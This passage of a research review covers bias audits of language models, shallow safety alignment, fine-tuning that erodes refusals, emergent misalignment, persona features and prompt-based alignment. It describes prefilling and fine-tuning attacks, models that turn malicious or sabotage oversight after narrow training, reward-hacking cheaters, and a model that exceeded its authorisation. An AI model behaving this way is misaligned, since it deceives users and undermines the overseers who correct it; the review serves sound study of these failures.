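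To check this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues copied the model's internal numbers for "black" and "white" from the association prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this moved the answer towards colour by almost exactly as much as numbers from prompts that were explicitly about colour. Numbers for the names moved it towards race. The base model leaned very slightly towards race in every case.

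Sun and colleagues argue that alignment training suppresses biased answers when the model's internal state represents race, and has little effect when it doesn't. Linking the colour black with guilt needn't involve a judgement about Black people, since many ordinary phrases use black for bad things. The paper counts this link as bias because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but the sixfold increase shouldn't be used to estimate discrimination against applicants or defendants.

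### Hiring tests that disagree about who loses

Employers already use software to screen applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes this case and reports a large test of newer models. The results contradict the simple view that models are prejudiced against Black applicants.

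Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job advertisements. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved job applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. In a large field experiment with real employers, the gap was 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested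 for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

A small average gap can hide many individual decisions that depend on a name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs (3,643). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points in favour of Black names. An applicant can still lose an interview because of a name, even when such losses are spread across both groups.

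Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first reversed the old bias and later moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, and would resemble how newer reward models overcorrected for length. But the study compares different models rather than one model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether training amplifies bias or leaves it in place. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, and Meta has published its base version, so running the same test on that version would be a good start.

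Other hiring studies also find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. But in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, gave women lower recommendation scores when a job advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. Language about cooperation partly reversed this. Coded language of exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more, with an effect of 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum).

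That bias was overt, because its main cause was an explicit label for the candidate's group. So models can still discriminate when the prompt states someone's race or gender. Again, no test compared the models before and after training.

| Study | How the prompt shows the group | What the model decides | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Which occupations suit the writer | Speakers of African American English |
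| Bai and colleagues | Names or group labels | Which of two people gets which job or task | Usually the marginalised group |
| Gao and colleagues | Names on matched profiles | Whether to interview one candidate | In models since 2024, White and male candidates, or nobody |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Explicit labels | How strongly to recommend a candidate | Women and non-White candidates under some wordings |

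Differences in study design can explain much of the disagreement. A model asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate can approve both, while a model choosing between two jobs must give someone the worse one. The models also differ in age, and Gao and colleagues switched off reasoning where they could. The newer results don't show that dialect prejudice has disappeared, because those tests put every candidate's details in the same format, which removed any trace of dialect.

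A language model that treats names equally in a hiring test could still produce unequal decisions about patients or borrowers. Hospitals increasingly use language models for triage, patient education and clinical documentation, according to *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, and a patient's own words could reveal a dialect that a list of qualifications would not. In lending, Gao and colleagues cite a study by Fuster and others, which found that better predictions from older kinds of machine learning widened the differences between racial groups.

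### Do word associations predict decisions?

One objection to association tests is that a model harms nobody by pairing "wedding" with "Julia". The tests matter only if they predict how the model treats people, and psychologists still disagree about how well the human version predicts behavior.

Bai and colleagues found some support for the link by having GPT-4 complete an association test and a related decision in the same prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If GPT-4 discriminated in half of its decisions at a score of 0, it would do so in about 73% at a score of 1. Associations measured from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, predicted the decisions less well.

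This design probably makes the link between the model's associations and its decisions look stronger than it is in ordinary use. The associations were already in the text when the model made its decision, so it may have just stayed consistent with what it had written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the associations. When they instead asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person, the bias shrank but didn't vanish.

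Sun and colleagues' results give a stronger reason for doubt. Their aligned model linked "black" with guilt and weapons in nine out of ten answers, but leaned the other way when the prompts used names. An employer relying on the first result would have expected discrimination against Black applicants, but in the hiring test with names, a related Llama model favoured them.

But the hiring tests don't show that associations are harmless either. The choice of test can influence the result about as much as the candidate's group does, according to the subtitle of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which is about audits of decisions in general. Dialect also affected judgements about jobs and crimes in models that wrote only good things about African Americans when asked about them. An association score is therefore useful as a warning, but an employer still has to test the model on the decision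 it will make, using the kinds of text applicants write.

### Making a model notice race

Developers usually try to remove unwanted concepts from a model, but Sun and colleagues tried to strengthen the concept of race in the aligned Llama 3 8B. Their theory was that a model can't suppress a racial association it doesn't represent as racial.

The researchers first took the model's internal representations of "black" and "white" from a prompt explicitly about race and inserted them while the model was answering the association prompts. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The method worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect in the later ones.

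Further training worked better. The researchers wrote 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race, then trained a small set of added weights on them. The table shows the results for the early and late layers. BBQ is a standard set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers.

| Layers trained | Biased associations | Agreement with openly biased statements | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer given |
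|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Training every layer cut agreement with openly biased statements to 0.5%. But the model then gave no clear answer 16.8% of the time, even on some questions that the text answered, and often wrote something positive about the groups instead. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from evasion, and a model that avoids the question isn't much use to someone who needs a decision. Training only the early layers still removed most of the measured bias and led to far fewer unclear answers.

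This repair changes only how the model interprets two ambiguous words, and a tweet in African American English may contain neither. A model trained to interpret "black" and "white" as racial terms might also bring up race in a question about chess pieces, and Sun and colleagues warn that they tested only a few other tasks. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes research on reducing covert bias as still limited.

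A more direct fix for dialect prejudice would be to train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect and penalise differences between its answers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A developer could create such pairs cheaply by translating existing prompts, but would have to decide which differences to penalise, since users may welcome a reply in their own dialect but not a worse job recommendation.

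## Why behaviour learned from feedback breaks under changed conditions

A model that has learned to behave well can stop doing so when conditions change. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of Meta's aligned models, complied with 1.5% of the harmful requests in one test. After further training on harmless summaries of conversations, it complied with 23.4%.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Safety training may change little more than the opening words of an answer. Further training may pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Or the feedback may never have covered the situations where the model fails. All of these could be true at once, but they suggest different fixes.

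### Safety in the opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced much of the problem to how aligned models refuse. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The aligned models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

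The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. When their answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. People who open with a refusal rarely go on to help, and base models learn this pattern from ordinary text. Alignment training can therefore get nearly all of its measured effect by making a refusal the most likely opening.

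To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

A model can do well in tests even if training has changed only how its answers open. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening times the probability that the model carries on from there. Suppose a base model opens harmfully 70% of the time and then carries on 90% of the time, so that 63% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts harmful openings to 0.1% but doesn't change how often the model carries on from them, only 0.09% of its answers are harmful. The model looks almost perfectly safe, but it would still carry on nine times out of ten if an answer opened harmfully.

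The aligned Llama had a milder form of this weakness. After five harmful tokens, the model continued the answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% after 40 tokens.

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't write answers that begin with dangerous instructions and end in a refusal. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the language model's own answers, and a model that reliably refuses produces almost none that start badly. Training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) is usually an advantage, but here those answers rarely show the weakness.

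Qi and colleagues then supplied the missing examples by training the aligned Llama on 256 answers that start harmfully and turn into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usual behaviour. When an answer began with 40 harmful tokens, the retrained model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0% before this training. The success rates of two other kinds of attack on the same requests also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, a measure of general quality, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

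This is a large improvement, but attackers can still break the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker who succeeds 57% of the time would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. At a 4.5% success rate, reaching a similar chance would take about 50 tries, which would hinder a casual user much more than a determined attacker.

Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses 200 unsafe answers to compare standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Over the whole answer, staged training suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO in all three models tested. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. Standard DPO therefore has some effect that far into an answer, so alignment can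 be more or less shallow.

The weakness also seems to lie more in what a model does than in what it represents. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that language models' internal activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers got longer. The signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. The model has the information that an answer is harmful, even where training hasn't connected that information to a refusal.

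### Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safety

If safety depends on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should preserve it during later training. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the fine-tuning objective. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the example answers. Their version multiplies the push on each token by a weight

w = 2 / (1 + (π_new/π_aligned)^β)

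Here π_new is the token's current probability and π_aligned is its probability in the aligned model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. As in RLHF, a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 with a β of 2 and 0.89 with a β of 0.1. Fine-tuning can therefore barely change the opening of an answer but can change the rest almost freely.

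The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Training data | Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Conversation summaries | Gemma 7B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | Gemma 7B | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
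| School mathematics | Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| School mathematics | Gemma 7B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Protecting the opening removed most of the damage to Llama. When the researchers fine-tuned on deliberately harmful examples, Llama's rate rose to 88.9% with ordinary training and to 4.6% with the protection. The models learned their new tasks about as well as before, except that Llama solved 37.4% of the mathematics problems instead of 41.7%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could adopt this objective, but this would not protect models whose weights are public, because whoever trains them chooses the objective.

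Gemma's small losses show that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always destroy safe behaviour, and that the same data can affect two models of similar size very differently. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible reasons for such losses. Safety may depend on a small fraction of a model's parameters, and the effect of new data may depend on its content or on how closely it resembles the alignment data.

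The losses can be much larger in unfavourable cases. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of three models that take sound as input, fine-tuning on harmless audio data raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had specially filtered the data, so this is closer to a worst case than to what a typical customer would see.

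### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that a model keeps a tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more text than alignment.

They treat a language model as a text compressor. A program can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict text well is therefore the same as training it to compress the text into fewer bits.

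Suppose one model of limited size has to compress both its pretraining text and its alignment data. It can't fit both perfectly, so it has to lose accuracy on some of the data. If there are 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 15 billion of alignment data, an extra thousandth of a bit per pretraining token adds as much to the compressed size as an extra bit per alignment token. The model therefore reaches the smallest total size by preserving its fit to the pretraining text.

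Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for a small third dataset, which represents later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the fit to each earlier dataset changes at a rate inversely proportional to that earlier dataset's size. With the numbers above, the fit to the alignment data would change about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

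The theorem assumes a particular distribution of probability over possible answers, and the researchers say that its exact form needs testing. More seriously, the argument treats the three datasets as if the model compressed them together. In practice, developers train on one after another, and fine-tuning normally includes no pretraining text, so nothing in that stage directly rewards the model for continuing to fit that text. The proof makes elasticity plausible, but most of the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

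In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model at successive points in supervised fine-tuning, then trained each version on the others' answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. But the difference in loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and an earlier version's answers may simply be easier to predict.

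In another experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but got worse faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is surprising, and worrying if it holds for much larger models.

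The second stage, however, used opposing data, so it pushed the models in the bad direction rather than just letting them drift. Neutral data is a better test of drift, but the results are mixed. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on summaries and database queries made Llama much less safe but left Gemma almost unchanged. Both models had learned from far more pretraining text than alignment data, so the ratio between the two probably can't explain the difference.

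### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Later training can also create harmful behaviour that the original model didn't have. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

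The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The questions leave a lot of room for misaligned answers, so these rates don't estimate how often a model would give them in everyday use.

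Three controls narrowed down the cause:

- Models that learned from secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough.
- Models that learned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but showed no similar change elsewhere. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.
- Models that learned from the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it (for a class, say), also stayed normal.

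The last control is the most revealing because the answers were identical and only the apparent reason for them differed. From this result, Betley and colleagues hypothesised that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to show during training, as well as their content.

These results fit poorly with the two earlier explanations. A weaker habit of refusing can't explain why a model still refuses harmful requests but gives malicious replies to innocent ones. A simple return to pretraining can't explain the results either, because the effect also appears when training starts from a base model. The base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B became misaligned after training on insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers when trained on secure code instead. Bad code and malicious answers were hard to tell apart in that test, so the exact rates mean little, but the difference from the secure-code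 control is clear.

Stopping the training early wouldn't produce a model that had fully learned the coding task without the misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested the aligned version of the same Qwen model every ten steps. The insecure and secure versions began to differ in how misaligned they were after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at the task.

### Bad advice and familiar villains

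OpenAI researchers found that insecure code isn't the only training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets made it broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects didn't. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

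Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and the model became misaligned on other subjects too. Because a reward is a number and contains far less information than a written answer, they take this as a sign that the broad behaviour was already easy for the model to reach. Safety training gave some protection in reinforcement learning, since a version of o3-mini without it became substantially more misaligned, but it made no meaningful difference in supervised fine-tuning.

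One explanation begins in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the internal pattern for a malicious character. That pattern also affects what the model writes about politics, money or boredom, so its answers on those subjects change too. This would explain why training on insecure code did not cause wider changes when the user in the training examples had asked for such code, since a helpful character could have written it.

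To test the idea, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential feature was usually active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

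Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues have since found much the same in four open models, as they report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Changing single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

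The tendency also seems to exist before the bad training starts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Soligo and others in which separately trained models moved in nearly the same internal direction, and another study that traced such directions back to pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. They also tried different training schedules to teach the model the narrow task without the broad change, but none clearly worked.

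The persona account currently has the best support, but it isn't settled. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that its main rivals, which stress implied intent or the training process, rest on different models and data, so nobody can compare them fairly. The accounts may also overlap, because implied intent could determine which character a model imitates.

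### How much bad data it takes, and how easy the repair is

A few wrong answers accidentally included in the training data probably won't make a model misaligned. In OpenAI's tests with 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the ordinary test still found no misalignment. Monitoring such features could therefore give developers an early warning, at least of a kind of misbehaviour they already know about.

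More realistic data had milder effects. Training on incorrect answers written by people made models broadly misaligned only if the models also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often. Human raters who sometimes reward persuasive mistakes influence a model less than a grader that always rewards them, and no experiment has shown that ordinary preference labels cause emergent misalignment.

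Inspecting training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The remaining sequences would have looked harmless to a reviewer, but training another model on them could still make it misaligned.

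The repair can take few examples. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But some other kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after longer training, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

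Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, warn against relying on such quick recoveries. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples were enough to realign it, and it then seemed resistant to the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

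Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than others have claimed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* replies that the difference in length was in the good answers Rao's team generated, not in the data of the studies they criticise. Matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but left the misalignment. The reply seems right about the original effect, but the experiment is still a good reason to train a model on bad data again to check any claim of a lasting repair.

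Repairs can also be incomplete. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that describes pictures. After narrow training, the model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the image, and the judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further harmless training, its description was judgemental and stereotyped, and scored 55. This single example doesn't show how common partial repairs are.

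Part of the disagreement comes from the usual test, which counts an answer as misaligned if a language model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The result can change with the choice of judge, thresholds and questions, of which there are only a handful. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out items on the same subject as the bad training. Across eight open models and 13 datasets, models with the same score on the old test often misbehaved in very different ways.

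Their controls support the original finding. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a matching model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. They ran each combination only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but the contrast between training on good and bad answers appeared across many models and subjects.

### Situations that nobody rated

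The recovery experiment by Qi and colleagues is the most direct evidence that gaps in the training examples matter. The aligned Llama had presumably seen few or no answers that recover from a bad start, and training it on a few hundred of them removed most of the weakness. Shallow alignment is in this sense one such gap, and the added examples also fixed problems beyond the case they covered.

Unfamiliar subjects seem to cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues found weaker political leans outside the training data, and Malik and colleagues got poorer results with a different mix of prompts. Language is another gap. HH-RLHF contains only English comparisons, so a developer who relies on it has to assume that the preferences carry over to Hindi or Swahili.

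Gaps in testing can hide a failure as well. When Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code models to put answers in the form of Python code, all of them gave misaligned answers more often, including models that had seemed fine when answering in ordinary prose. Other models misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. A developer who tested either kind of model with ordinary questions would have judged it safe.

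Long tasks are even harder to cover with human feedback. An annotator can read two answers of a few hundred words, but can't easily judge hundreds of actions a model takes on its own, some of which go beyond what the user allowed. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

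That decision shows that alignment failures persist in the most capable models, but not that human feedback caused this failure. Such models also learn from tasks that a program scores, and a program that checks only whether the task is finished could reward a model for overstepping its limits. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with cheating on programming problems is a small example of automatic scoring teaching bad behaviour without a human rater.

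OpenAI's tests worked better than they had for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. This time they revealed the problem, and the company held the model back.

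## What instructions and examples in the prompt can and cannot fix

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on a version of GPT-4, told a New York Times journalist that it would like to be human and was in love with him. Microsoft quickly changed the system prompt, the hidden text that a developer places before every user's message. The new instructions were to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience, and not to be accusatory or impolite. The chatbot's behaviour then became much more acceptable, as Millière (2023) recounts in *The Alignment Problem in Context*.

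Instructions and examples in the prompt work because a language model's probabilities depend on all the text before the next token. If that text is a series of questions with polite, careful answers, another polite, careful answer becomes the likely continuation. The weights stay the same, so the effect disappears when the developer removes the prompt. The clearest tests of in-context alignment use base models, because any good behaviour in them must come from pretraining and the prompt.

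### Three examples in place of training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) introduces a fixed prompt called URIAL. It begins with an instruction to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Next come three questions with example answers, about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The example answers are friendly and detailed, with numbered lists where they suit the question. The answer about torture is a refusal, with sympathy and a suggestion to go to the authorities. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues from there. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

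The researchers collected answers to 1,000 requests and had OpenAI's models rate each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the average ratings.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Version trained by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

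Two of the three base models beat their trained versions, and the best came close to GPT-4's 4.80. The style of the examples mattered a lot. With three plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B scored 3.18. Choosing new examples to match each request's subject raised this to 3.72, still well below its score with URIAL's three fixed examples.

Prompting a base model can also avoid some of the damage from fine-tuning. Mistral's fine-tuned version denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the prompted base model gave the new name. The fine-tuned Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. These are single cases, but they show that a fine-tuned model isn't better at everything.

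URIAL needs no preference labels of its own, but its examples imitate the style of models trained with them. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer in lists, presumably because human raters had rewarded lists, and wrote their examples in the same style. A developer who copies this style may also copy the raters' preference for lists.

### What the base model could already write

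To see what fine-tuning had changed, researchers compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. They had the chat model write answers, then checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model had chosen. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank later in the answer. Words that carried the facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about the smallest dog breed, were mostly the base model's first choice.

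This is good evidence that the knowledge in the answers came mostly from pretraining. But the base model was given the chat model's words up to each position, so it never had to produce the right opening or recover from a bad one. Even then, its top choice of token would differ from the chat model's at about 56 positions in a 250-token answer. A few such differences can determine whether the model refuses, which fits the finding that safety training mainly affects an answer's opening words.

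Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether a prompted base model could reproduce a chat model's whole answer. They measured overlap as the number of distinct word stems found in both answers, divided by the number found in either. On open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset, two answers by Llama 2 Chat to the same question had an average overlap of 0.34. With the best prompt, the closest of five base model answers had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the overlap was 0.36 between two chat model answers and 0.31 between the base and chat models' answers.

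The comparison favours the base model in two ways. It compares the base model's best of five attempts with an average, and the best prompts included a summary of the answer the base model was meant to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can produce such an answer given strong hints about the content, but not that a developer could do without the trained model, which had to write the answer before anyone could summarise it. The researchers also tested only models with up to seven billion parameters.

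Lake and colleagues also found that training made answers to the same controversial question more similar, but that each answer included more viewpoints. The base model wrote 37 words on average and mostly took one side, while the chat model wrote 412 and usually presented both. Similarity between answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The URIAL prompt moved the base model part of the way toward the chat model, to 203 words and a similarity of 0.23. They found little sign that training had suppressed useful information, though they warn that their comparison can't detect viewpoints missing from the base model itself.

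### A larger gap on newer models

URIAL looked less impressive on newer models and a different test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores an answer and then a reply to a follow-up request, each out of 10. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Trained, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Trained, second answer |
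|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the original study, still did well when prompted with URIAL. The average gap between its prompted and trained versions was 0.09 points, compared with 2.34 for Llama 3 70B. On first answers, the two models' prompted scores were almost the same, and the gap was wider for Llama 3 because its trained version scored higher than Llama 2's. On second answers, Llama 3 also scored lower than Llama 2 when prompted.

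Models prompted with URIAL struggle with follow-ups partly because all three of its examples are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's score for second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original examples and added three two-part examples under a separate label, the score rose to 6.71, still a full point below the trained version's.

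Adding many examples didn't close the gap either. The researchers fitted as many examples as they could into the prompt from SkillMix, a high-quality dataset, which came to around 50 for a Mistral model and over 200 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for first answers improved up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples and then levelled off, while scores for second answers fell below those of the base model with no examples.

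Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding many. The researchers picked a fourth example from 100 candidates, choosing the one that most improved Llama 3.1 8B's results on MT-Bench, and the model's score for first answers rose from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the trained version. Because the researchers chose the examples using the same benchmark, some of the gain may not carry over to other uses. On a second benchmark, the model's win rate rose from 7.3% to 8.6% with one extra example, then fell to 8.2% with three extra examples.

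When few examples are available, though, prompting is a serious alternative to training. For Llama 3.1 8B, putting 3 to 30 examples in the prompt gave better first answers than fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. But unlike prompting with the same examples, fine-tuning also improved second answers, even though the examples contained only single exchanges.

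All these scores are out of date. The newest base model tested is Llama 3.1, from 2024, and the researchers could include the base version of GPT-4 only because OpenAI gave them special access. A two-point gap on MT-Bench is weak evidence about a model from 2026. More recent experiments mostly use prompts to try to correct a particular habit in models that have already been through feedback training. The 2026 experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that context still affects such models and can make their answers more varied but also more sycophantic.

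### Small changes that ruin a prompt

Examples help only if the base model can find the right pattern in them. Zhao and colleagues examined this in prompts by testing their parts separately. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores for first answers with URIAL's three examples and with the six examples they found by search.

| Contents of the prompt | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the right answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
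| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Right answers in the wrong order | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Answers to a different type of question | 3.73 | 4.36 |

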